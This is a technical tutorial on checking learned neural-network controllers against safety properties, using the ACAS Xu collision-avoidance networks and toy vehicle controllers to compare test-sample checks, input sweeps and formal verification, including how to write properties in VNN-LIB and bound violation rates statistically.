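# Checking that a learned controller never issues a forbidden command in a danger zone: test samples, input sweeps and formal verification

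## Learned controllers and the three ways of checking them

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A simple one, such as a thermostat, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Engineers can write a controller like that by hand as a few rules. For harder tasks, they often train one by adjusting the numbers inside a flexible mathematical function, usually a small neural network, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), such learned controllers have become common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems.

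A learned controller must never issue certain commands in certain situations. For example, a collision-avoidance system must not report "all clear" while another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The danger zone is the set of inputs on which a given command is forbidden (or required), and a safety property is the claim that the controller obeys this rule on every input in the zone. Nobody can confirm such a property by reading the network, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Engineers can instead run the controller on test data that happen to fall in the danger zone, run it on many points they choose from the zone, or prove mathematically that it obeys the rule on every input in the zone.

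### From measurements to a command

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each made of nodes that hold one number apiece. The first layer holds the measurements and the last one the outputs; the layers in between are "hidden". To compute its value, a node multiplies each value in the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds one more fixed number, the bias. In a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") each hidden node then replaces a negative result by zero and leaves a positive one alone:

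ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Layer i computes zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where the matrix Wᵢ contains the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ contains its biases. The output layer normally leaves out the ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. In the controllers discussed here, each output is a score for one possible command, and a fixed rule, such as "take the highest", determines the command from these scores.

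A small example is a controller for a cart rolling toward a wall. It receives the distance to the wall, d, in metres, and the speed, v, in metres per second, and chooses between two commands, *brake* and *go on*. The controller is a network with two hidden nodes, h₁ = ReLU(v − d) and h₂ = ReLU(v + d − 5). It scores *brake* as h₁ and *go on* as h₂ + 0.25, and issues the command with the higher score. At 1 m and 4 m/s, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the controller issues *brake*, which scores 3 against 0.25. At 6 m and 2 m/s, v − d is −4, so h₁ is 0, while h₂ is 3. The controller therefore issues *go on*, which scores 3.25 against 0.

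Every ReLU node is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it outputs zero). The scores are linear formulas in the inputs, and these formulas change only where a node switches state. The cart's network has at most four combinations of active and inactive nodes, but a network with 300 hidden nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, far too many to go through one by one.

### ACAS Xu

Most research on checking learned controllers has at some point used one real example, ACAS Xu. It is the variant for unmanned aircraft of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that warn of an impending collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers first built it as a lookup table rather than a neural network. They modelled the encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder) as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, and computed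 a score for every advisory in each of millions of possible encounter states.

According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the table took up hundreds of gigabytes, or just over 2 GB after the removal of states in areas where the scores vary smoothly. Certified aircraft computers are often old, and replacing them is slow and expensive, so the team aimed for less than 120 MB. They trained a single large network to reproduce the scores, and it needed 2.4 MB. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (about 1.3 per 10,000 encounters against 1.5), but evaluating it took fifty times as long as looking up the table. So they divided the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. Only one of these networks runs at a time, which brought the running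 time back to that of the table.

Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them only select the network. These are the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, written τ, with nine. The other five are the inputs of whichever network is running:

- ρ, the distance from the ownship to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
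- ψ, the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- v_own, the ownship's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0 degrees per second.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the notation that later work has kept. Each network is written with two subscripts, the first for the previous advisory and the second for the value of τ. The advisories are numbered in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and τ takes the values 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, so N₂,₃ is used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and five seconds remain. (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype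 is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the sixth value as 50 instead of 40.) When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ is 0 and only the five networks N₁,₁ to N₅,₁ are used. Each of the 45 networks is tiny by the standards of current AI, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes, 300 in all, and roughly 13,000 weights and biases.

Papers differ on whether the lowest or the highest score marks the best advisory. In the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, it is the lowest. Regulations kept the original training data private, so some researchers have trained substitutes, and in these the highest score tends to mark the best advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used this convention in HorizontalCAS, an open imitation published with *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural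 Networks via Input Quantization*, also used it for networks that they trained on a modified version of HorizontalCAS. A check that assumes the wrong convention tests whether the forbidden command is the worst one instead of the best, which is usually a much easier test to pass.

The networks are a research prototype. The published ACAS Xu standard still relies on lookup tables totalling 5 GB (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025, *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*). The networks are useful to researchers because they are small, public and address a problem that matters.

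### Why average performance says little about the danger zone

Training reduces the total error over all examples, so a region with few examples contributes little to that total, however important the region is.

When Julian and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu table into a large neural network, the network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in only 2.02% of states. But in states where the table's advisory was a turn, the network matched it 90–94% of the time, even after the researchers had changed the training to penalise wrong choices more heavily. With the ordinary squared-error penalty, it matched 72–74% of the time. The overall figure is presumably better because the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" in most states, and those states are easy to get right.

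A danger zone can contain very few of the states used to measure a network's accuracy. Jia and Rinard evaluated their networks on a table of 860,672 states, and the better one agreed with the table in 98.54% of them. They examined one property, which concerns a nearby intruder, and its danger zone contains 60 of those states. A network could issue the wrong command in all 60 and lose less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

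### The three checks

The check that takes the least effort uses **extracted samples**. The tester selects the samples in an existing test set whose inputs lie in the danger zone, runs the controller on them and counts forbidden commands. If the test set comes from real operation, these samples are situations that actually occur, which is an advantage over artificial points. The weakness is that few samples may lie in the zone. Ten thousand states drawn at random from Jia and Rinard's table would contain, on average, fewer than one from the zone just described. A clean result shows only that no violation was seen in the samples, and its strength as evidence depends on how many there were and where in the zone they lay.

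In a **sweep**, the tester fixes the limits of the danger zone and runs the controller on thousands or millions of points inside it, at random or on a regular grid, so the result no longer depends on what happened to be in the test set. Small networks run so fast that this takes little computing time. Finding no violation proves only that the tested points are safe, because the inputs are continuous and no finite number of runs covers them all. Katz and colleagues raise the same objection to testing ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, since faulty behaviour can still exist between the tested points. The exception is a controller that rounds its inputs to a finite set of values before they reach the network (input quantization). A sweep can then include every input the network will ever receive, as Jia and Rinard proposed for ACAS Xu. This works only with few inputs, because the number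 of combinations multiplies with each one.

**Formal verification** uses a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and the property and analyses entire sets of inputs at once, for example by computing limits that the scores cannot exceed anywhere in the danger zone. If it succeeds, it proves that no input in the zone can violate the property, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has run. It can also return an input that violates the property, or stop without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition for these tools, in which a tool earns points for a correct proof or a correct violation and nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, though verifiers now settle most of the questions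 about them far faster than in 2017.

How these approaches compare depends on the system. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes formal methods as rigorous but limited by the network's architecture and the complexity of the region. It describes simulation-based testing as more flexible but only as good as its coverage of operating conditions. For a network with five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, all three checks are feasible, so there is little reason to choose only one. An input sweep takes minutes and may find a violation before anyone has set up a verifier.

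### Counterexamples, soundness and completeness

Suppose the cart must never receive *go on* when the wall is at most 2.5 m away and the speed is between 3 and 4 m/s. At 2.5 m and 3 m/s, both hidden nodes equal 0.5, so the controller issues *go on*, which scores 0.75 against 0.5. That input is a counterexample because it lies in the danger zone and produces the forbidden command. One counterexample refutes the property, whichever check produced it, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. The competition's organisers do this for every counterexample a tool submits.

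A claim that *no* counterexample exists is harder to confirm, so it matters whether the verifier is sound. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if it reports "holds" only when the property does hold. A sound verifier can never report "holds" for the cart's 2.5-metre rule. A program that tries a thousand random points and then reports "holds" is unsound, because it may have missed a counterexample. Unsound programs can still be useful. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include one called SobolBox, whose developer describes its "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

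A verifier is complete if it can settle every case given enough time. If the cart's danger zone covers only distances of at most 2 m, the rule holds because *brake* outscores every other command by at least 0.75 everywhere in the zone. A complete verifier will eventually prove this, but it may take longer than anyone is willing to wait. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" because its bounds on the scores are correct but too loose to separate them. That result is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

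### One command and a whole trajectory

All of the properties so far are open-loop, meaning that they concern a single run of the network, from one set of measurements to one command. An example is "the cart never receives *go on* within 2 m of the wall at 3 to 4 m/s". A closed-loop property, such as "the cart never hits the wall", concerns the controller and the machine acting on each other over time. This closed-loop property does not follow from the open-loop rule.

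Suppose the brakes slow the cart by 3 m/s every second. A cart approaching at 4 m/s receives *go on* until the wall is about 2.4 m away, then *brake*. It needs 2.7 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s, even though the controller never broke the 2-metre rule.

The same gap exists for aircraft. ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second. Each turn changes the measurements used for the next advisory, and the current advisory helps to select the next network. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore regard the open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks as sanity checks that a sensible network should pass, but that do not guarantee safety over time. Bak and Tran later found encounters in which following the networks' advisories ends in a collision, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

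## Writing the safety property down

A rule such as "never accelerate when an obstacle is close" is clear enough for a human driver. To check it on a learned controller, engineers have to write it as a formula over the controller's inputs and outputs, with a number for every limit. Test samples, sweeps and verifiers all use that formula, so a mistake in it undermines the results of all three.

### Inputs, ranges and units

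The formula can only refer to quantities that the network receives. Take a vehicle whose controller receives two measurements: the distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead, and the closing speed w, which is the rate at which that distance shrinks. The controller chooses between *brake* and *accelerate*. "Close" now has to become a condition on d and w. A limit on distance alone would be a poor choice, because 25 m is plenty at walking pace and very little at 15 m/s. Suppose the engineers settle on this danger zone:

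10 m ≤ d ≤ 30 m and 5 m/s ≤ w ≤ 15 m/s

The zone is a rectangle if there are two inputs and a five-dimensional box if there are five. Every input needs a range, including those the original sentence leaves out. An input that does not matter to the rule gets its full range.

Verifiers work on bounded regions, so a range that lacks an upper or lower limit needs one. In one of the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues defined, a "distant" intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, with no upper limit. In practice, the upper limit is 60,760 feet, the largest distance in the networks' input range.

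Angle limits are easy to get wrong because of their units and because angles wrap around. The ACAS Xu properties give angles in radians, measured counter-clockwise, from −π to π. A limit of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, so reading it as 0.06 degrees makes the zone 57 times too narrow. An intruder that flies straight at the ownship has a relative heading of π, which is the same direction as −π. The condition "ψ ≥ 3.10" therefore covers head-on intruders that deviate slightly to one side, but the property needs a second box to cover those that deviate slightly to the other, whose headings lie just above −π.

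### Input scaling

Training works better when all inputs have similar sizes, so most networks receive scaled values instead of raw measurements. The usual scaling subtracts a typical value and divides by a typical spread. For the vehicle, let

x₁ = (d − 10) / 20 and x₂ = (w − 5) / 10

so that both inputs run from 0 to 1 over the danger zone. This is a convenience for a small example. A real network's scaling covers its entire operating range, and the danger zone is often a thin slice of it.

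In ACAS Xu, the limits in feet and their scaled values can look very different. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR (a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers), gives the scaled limits of two properties. Comparing them with the limits in feet shows that the scaling subtracts about 19,791 feet from a distance and divides the result by 60,261 feet. A distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.3035 to −0.2986. The limit of 55,947.691 feet becomes exactly 0.6, so it was presumably set as 0.6 and then converted to feet.

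If someone forgets to scale a distance of 1,500 feet, the verifier analyses an intruder 90 million feet away and returns an answer without an error message.

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) removed this source of error from a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. They wrote the property in clinical units, such as degrees Celsius and kilograms, and wrote the scaling as a function in the specification. The function reads its means and standard deviations from data files, so nobody converts limits by hand.

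### The output condition

Write s_j(x) for the score of command j on input x, and D for the danger zone. If the highest score wins, "never issue command c" becomes:

for every x in D: max over j ≠ c of s_j(x) > s_c(x)

In words, at every point in the zone some other command beats c, but it need not be the same command everywhere. If the vehicle had a third command, *coast*, the controller could keep the rule by braking in one part of the zone and coasting in another. A formula that required *brake* to beat *accelerate* everywhere would be stricter than the original sentence, and a check could then report violations where the controller had kept the rule.

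*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a water-monitoring drone near a coastline. The drone must never move left when its seven scaled inputs lie in certain ranges, for instance 0.1 to 0.2 for one input and 0.9 to 1 for four others. The output condition is max(a₀, a₂) > a₁, where a₁ is the score for "left".

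The difference between the two sides of such a condition is the margin:

m(x) = max over j ≠ c of s_j(x) − s_c(x)

The controller keeps the rule where m is positive. In the original ACAS Xu networks the lowest score wins, so the formula has to change to keep that meaning:

m(x) = s_c(x) − min over j ≠ c of s_j(x)

A tie gives a margin of zero, which the strict ">" counts as a violation. Whether that is right depends on how the code that picks a command from the scores breaks ties. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a simulated highway car with the commands brake, idle and accelerate. The car's software resolves every tie in favour of the lower speed, so a tie between *brake* and *accelerate* is harmless, and the paper includes this tie-breaking rule in its formulas. When nobody knows how the software resolves ties, it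 is safer to count them as violations.

It is easy to treat ties inconsistently when writing the property. CAISAR's ACAS Xu tutorial gives two versions of the rule "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score". In the explanation, the score must be greater than or equal to at least one other score, so a tie for lowest passes, but in the finished specification file it must be strictly greater, so the same tie fails. These are different properties, although they will nearly always agree because exact ties are rare in trained networks.

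### Controllers A and B

Two small networks for the vehicle serve as running examples from here on. Each has three hidden nodes, which depend only on the sum z = x₁ + x₂. The network combines them into one quantity:

t = ReLU(z − 1.19) − 2·ReLU(z − 1.25) + ReLU(z − 1.31)

Up to z = 1.19 all three terms are zero. Then t rises to 0.06 at z = 1.25, falls back to zero at z = 1.31 and stays there. *Brake* always scores 1 and *accelerate* scores k·t, where k is a fixed number. The highest score wins, so the margin of *brake* over *accelerate* is

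m = 1 − k·t

**Controller A** has k = 20. At a distance of 20 m and a closing speed of 12.5 m/s, x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.75, so z is 1.25 and t is 0.06. *Accelerate* then scores 1.2 and *brake* scores 1, so the margin is −0.2 and the controller accelerates towards the obstacle. The margin is zero or negative when t is at least 0.05, which happens when z is between 1.24 and 1.26. These inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 1.5% of the danger zone. At 20 m, the strip contains only closing speeds between 12.4 and 12.6 m/s.

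**Controller B** has k = 10. Its margin dips along the same diagonal, but never below 1 − 10 × 0.06 = 0.4, so it obeys the rule everywhere in the zone. A useful check has to tell the two controllers apart even though they issue the same command on the other 98.5% of the zone.

### The negation

A verifier usually receives the opposite of the rule, which describes the counterexample it should look for. For "never issue c", with the highest score winning, the negation is:

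there is an x in D such that s_c(x) ≥ s_j(x) for every j ≠ c

"For every input" has become "there is an input", "some other command scores higher than c" has become "c scores at least as high as every other command", and ">" has become "≥".

Verifiers often report "sat" (satisfiable) when they find an input that breaks the rule and "unsat" when they prove that there is none. "Sat" is easy to misread as "the controller satisfies the rule", which is the opposite of what it means. In their results, Katz and colleagues also use UNSAT for a property that holds.

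The change from ">" to "≥" matters in practice because Marabou, a widely used verifier, cannot handle strict inequalities. Negating a rule that contains "≤" produces ">", which Marabou cannot process as written. Sirman and colleagues therefore rewrote their dosing rules with strict inequalities so that the negations would contain only "≤" or "≥".

### The VNN-LIB format

VNN-LIB is the common language for these questions. A VNN-LIB file, called a query, lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier looks for an input that meets all of them. The network is in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a standard format for trained models.

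Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB language spread widely through the yearly verification competition, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 had no formal grammar and that solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output, and it could not state which kind of arithmetic an answer should apply to. Daggitt announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version has a precise grammar and meaning, and a query can now refer to several networks and to their hidden layers.

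Here is the vehicle's rule in the new version, without the opening line that gives the version number. Y[0] is the score for *brake* and Y[1] the score for *accelerate*:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The first four assertions describe the danger zone in scaled units. The last one negates the output condition by stating that *accelerate* beats or ties *brake*. The correct answer is "sat" for controller A, for example with X = (0.5, 0.75), and "unsat" for controller B. The same file works for both controllers because the declaration fixes only the number and type of the inputs and outputs. The user specifies the network file when starting the verifier.

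A deployed network rounds its calculations to a limited number of digits, but many verifiers analyse it as if the arithmetic were exact. In version 2.0, the type `real` explicitly permits this, and Roy and colleagues warn that the answer may then be wrong for the deployed network. Someone who wants an answer for the rounded arithmetic writes a type such as `float32` instead.

### Three ACAS Xu properties

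Katz and colleagues defined ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Properties 1, 3 and 9 each place a different kind of condition on the output. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Distant intruder, much slower than the ownship | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Nearby intruder, previous advisory "weak right" |
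| Networks | All 45 | All except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ | N₃,₃ only |
| ρ | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 2,000 to 7,000 |
| θ | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.4 to −0.14 |
| ψ | any | at least 3.10 | −3.141592 to −3.131592 |
| v_own | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | 100 to 150 |
| v_int | at most 60 | at least 960 | 0 to 150 |
| Output condition | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "Strong left" has the lowest score |

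Property 3 is a "never issue c" rule. With the outputs numbered from 0 in the same order as the advisories, so that Y[0] is "clear of conflict" and Y[3] is "strong left", the output part of its query is:

```
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

All four conditions must hold at once, because the controller issues "clear of conflict" only if that advisory's score is no higher than any other's.

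Property 9 is an "always issue c" rule. The intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose and flies in almost exactly the opposite direction, and the network must switch from a weak right turn to a strong left one. A single competitor that beats or ties "strong left" is enough to break the rule, so the conditions are now alternatives:

```
(assert (or (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[1] Y[3])
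            (<= Y[2] Y[3]) (<= Y[4] Y[3])))
```

Some verifiers do not accept "or", so the user, or a platform such as CAISAR, splits the query into four and runs each one separately. The property holds only if all four return "unsat".

Property 1 puts an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and slow, but it does not determine which command the network issues. The network issues the command with the lowest score. If it scored "clear of conflict" at 1,400 and "strong left" at 20, it would order an unnecessary sharp turn and still satisfy the property. A network that scored "clear of conflict" at 1,600 and everything else higher would violate the property even though it issued the right command.

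The limit also depends on how the designers scaled the scores. In the scaled units of the network file, 1,500 becomes about 3.991, and after retraining with a different scale the number would mean something else. Property 3 avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the five scores, which doesn't change if you add the same amount to all of them or multiply them all by the same positive number.

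A limit on an output makes more sense when the output is itself the command. The vancomycin network outputs only the dose, so an upper limit on its output directly restricts how much the patient receives.

### Where danger zones come from

Experts defined the ACAS Xu zones by picking situations in which the right advisory seemed obvious, and they chose round numbers for most of the limits. This method is quick and catches gross faults, but it doesn't ensure that the zones cover the situations that lead to accidents.

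A hazard analysis is more systematic. Engineers start from an accident, such as hitting the obstacle, and work backwards to the conditions under which a particular command would contribute to it. Marzari and colleagues similarly recorded the states in which their robots took unsafe actions during training, and defined a property by hand for the neighbourhood of each state. The resulting zones correspond to actual failures, but only those that occurred during training.

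The most rigorous source is a control envelope, which is a description of all the commands that are permitted in each state, together with a proof that any controller that stays within it is safe. Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a toy car at position p that must never reach position zero. The controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. Any velocity with p + T·v > 0 is safe, because the car cannot get to zero before the next decision. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, can prove that a controller that always obeys this condition keeps the car at positive positions forever. The property for the network follows directly:

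for every p > 0: the network's output v satisfies p + T·v > 0

This method, called VerSAILLE, takes the danger zone from the proof's invariant, the condition that remains true throughout every permitted run, and the output condition from the envelope. The section on trajectories explains what such a proof guarantees over time.

For the highway car, the envelope is calculated from stopping distances. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Suppose the controlled car travels at 20 m/s, the car in front travels at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². Suppose also that the car lengths require a gap of 5 m between their reference points. If both cars brake now, the controlled car needs 40 m to stop and the front car needs 10 m. The gap must therefore exceed 5 + 40 − 10 = 35 m, and this condition defines the zone.

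The output condition allows for the delay until the next decision, assumed here to be one second. A car that accelerates at 5 m/s² for that second covers 22.5 m, reaches 25 m/s and then needs 62.5 m to stop. The total is 85 m instead of 40 m, so *accelerate* is permitted only if the gap exceeds 80 m. By the same calculation, *idle* needs more than 55 m. At these speeds, *accelerate* is forbidden at any gap between 35 and 80 m. Expert judgement might have produced a similar figure, but without showing why 80 m is enough.

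However, this makes the formula more complicated. The limits contain squared speeds, so the zone has curved edges. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which also accepts polynomials.

Sirman and colleagues found a way to stay linear. The drug concentration after a dose follows a curve with exponential terms, but its peak is proportional to the dose, with a factor K that depends only on fixed properties of the patient. So the rule for the network is

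c + K · dose ≤ C_safe

where c is the current concentration and C_safe the highest safe one. The network only has to meet this linear condition, and a separate proof in the proof assistant Rocq takes care of the curve.

### Common mistakes

**Impossible states.** A box of independent ranges can contain combinations that never occur. Suppose the vehicle's controller also received the time to contact, which is d/w. A box over all three inputs would include a distance of 30 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and a time to contact of 1 second, although the real time is 6 seconds. A proof over the whole box is still valid for the states that can occur, but a counterexample may be a state that cannot occur, so someone has to check it. Adding conditions that link the inputs can exclude such states. For the highway network, which receives data on up to four other cars, Prebet and colleagues added constraints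 on how the input encodes a missing car.

A safety property can cover a zone too small to matter. Property 3 covers a distance range of only 300 feet, and the fractions covered by its five ranges multiply to about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. A proof for that zone implies nothing about an intruder at 1,900 feet. The zone also comes very late in an encounter. The aircraft approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same altitude they meet in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. A network that reports "clear of conflict" in this zone is certainly faulty, but a network that satisfies the property may still have warned far too late.

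If the highway car is 20 m behind the other car at the speeds above and the other car brakes hard, no command can prevent a crash. Every network would violate a rule that requires a safe outcome from that state, so the researchers excluded such states from the zone.

A single inequality sign can make a property impossible to satisfy. When Sirman and colleagues switched to strict inequalities, the dose had to be greater than zero and the resulting peak had to be strictly below C_safe. No dose can meet both conditions for a patient already at C_safe. The team therefore applied the strict rule only up to 99% of C_safe. Above that, it required the dose to be below a small threshold treated as zero.

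Separate rules can also conflict. If a second rule forbade *brake* whenever another vehicle is close behind, the two-command vehicle would have no permitted command when there was also an obstacle ahead. It is worth checking a few states where zones overlap to confirm that at least one command satisfies every rule.

A safety property can itself be at fault if it forbids acceptable behaviour, as Property 2 of the ACAS Xu set does. It requires that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-ranked advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks but judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

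**Some commands do not do what their names suggest.** In the highway study's written specification, *brake* always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, *brake* lowered a target speed by one step, and a separate program adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to *brake* by accelerating to 15 m/s. Proving when the network issues *brake* would have done little to establish when that car slows down. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

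### Camera images

All of this requires inputs for which people can name sensible ranges. A camera image is a long list of pixel brightnesses, and no range for any single pixel corresponds to "an obstacle is close". If every pixel may take any value, the zone consists almost entirely of meaningless noise, and a counterexample will probably be noise too. Allowing only slight changes to each pixel of one photograph limits the zone to near-copies of it, which leaves out the same scene in different light.

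*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem for a taxiing aircraft. The controller receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing, so it has 128 inputs. But only two numbers are needed to describe the aircraft's position: its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Ranges for these are easy to choose, for example up to 11 m to either side and up to 30 degrees.

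The team trained a second network, the generator, to produce a plausible runway image from these two numbers and two more between −1 and 1. The extra two represent differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so the researchers joined the two networks into one with four inputs. A danger zone for the combined network is a box, which ordinary verifiers can analyse. The researchers had to replace their first generator with a simpler ReLU network because most verifiers could not handle the original design.

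A proof obtained this way covers only the images that the generator can produce. To estimate how much the proof leaves out, the team computed the distance from each training image to the most similar image the generator can produce. This estimate is useful but limited, because all 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of one runway. Covering rain, snow or another airport would require new data and a new generator.

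Another option is a learned input characterizer, a small extra network that takes the values in one of the controller's hidden layers and classifies whether the image shows a certain situation, such as a road that bends to the right. Engineers train it on labelled images. The danger zone then consists of all hidden-layer values that the characterizer classifies as showing that situation and that lie within the limits seen in the training data. The rule might be that the controller never steers left on any of them. The verifier only has to analyse the layers after the chosen one, not the processing of pixels before it. The weak point is the characterizer's accuracy. If it misses a bend in an image, that image falls outside the zone and the proof does not cover it.

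## Checking on samples extracted from test data

Engineers can use the formula for a danger zone to filter data they already have for samples that fall inside the zone. The data don't need to be labeled with correct answers, because the rule alone determines which commands are violations.

### The procedure

The data should be held out, meaning that they played no part in training the controller. The tester then takes four steps:

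1. Keep only the samples that meet the danger-zone condition, after checking that the limits and the data use the same units.
2. Run the current controller on each of them. The command in the log is no substitute, because a human driver or an older version of the controller may have issued it.
3. Compute the margin for each sample and count the violations, which are the samples with a margin of zero or less.
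4. Report the number of samples, the number of violations, the smallest margin and where in the zone the samples lie.

If the danger zone's limits are in metres but the test data has been scaled, the filter may return no samples. The check then reports no violations only because it had nothing to test, so every result should include the number of samples checked.

To describe where the samples lie, the tester could divide the vehicle's danger zone into 20 boxes, each 5 m by 2 m/s, and count the samples in each. If a box is empty, the check provides no evidence about that part of the zone.

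The smallest margin can show a weakness that the count does not. Controller A wrongly accelerates in a strip that covers 1.5% of the zone, and its margin is below the usual value of 1 on either side of the strip. These side areas cover another 7.5% of the zone, so about 15 of 200 evenly spread samples would land there. The smallest of their margins would very probably be below 0.2, whereas the margin of controller B, which obeys the rule everywhere, is never below 0.4.

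The check is fast, since running a small network 200 times takes well under a second. It works on any controller that the tester can run, including networks far too large for a verifier. Any violation it finds occurs in a state that was really recorded. For a camera-based controller, if the log also contains the distance to the obstacle from another sensor, the tester can filter on that distance and run the controller on the matching images, without having to describe the danger zone in pixels.

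### What a clean result shows

Suppose the controller breaks the rule in a fraction p of the danger-zone states that occur in operation. If the tester draws n of those states independently, the probability of finding no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate may still be above the limit, but such a rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20.

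Suppose the vehicle's log contains 10,000 states, of which 200 lie in the danger zone, and the controller issues no forbidden command in any of those 200. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in the danger zone is then 1.5%.

| Clean samples in the zone | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Logged states needed if 2% lie in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
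| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 150 million |

An upper limit of 1.5% on the violation rate is weak evidence that the controller obeys a safety rule. If the vehicle chooses a command every second and spends 2% of its time in the zone, it makes 72 choices there per hour. A violation rate of 1.5% would then mean about one forbidden command an hour. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples without a violation, and collecting them at 72 per hour would take nearly five years of continuous driving.

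Controller A could pass this check. If the 200 samples are drawn uniformly at random from the zone, each has a 1.5% chance of hitting the strip, and all of them miss it with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the samples are distributed unevenly, the controller may pass every time. Every state in the strip has a closing speed of at least 7.4 m/s, so a log from a car park where closing speeds stay below 7 m/s will never expose the fault, however long the log is. The limit of 1.5% is correct for that car park, where the true rate is zero, but it doesn't apply to a road.

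The same formula works for any part of the zone. If only ten of the 200 samples have closing speeds above 10 m/s, the limit for that half of the zone is 26%.

### When the limit does not apply

The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that they come from the same mix of states the controller will meet in use. Recorded data often violate both assumptions. There may also be very few samples, because the filter finds fewer dangerous states in logs of better driving. Engineers can stage dangerous situations on a test track, but the samples then reflect their choice of situations rather than how often each one occurs.

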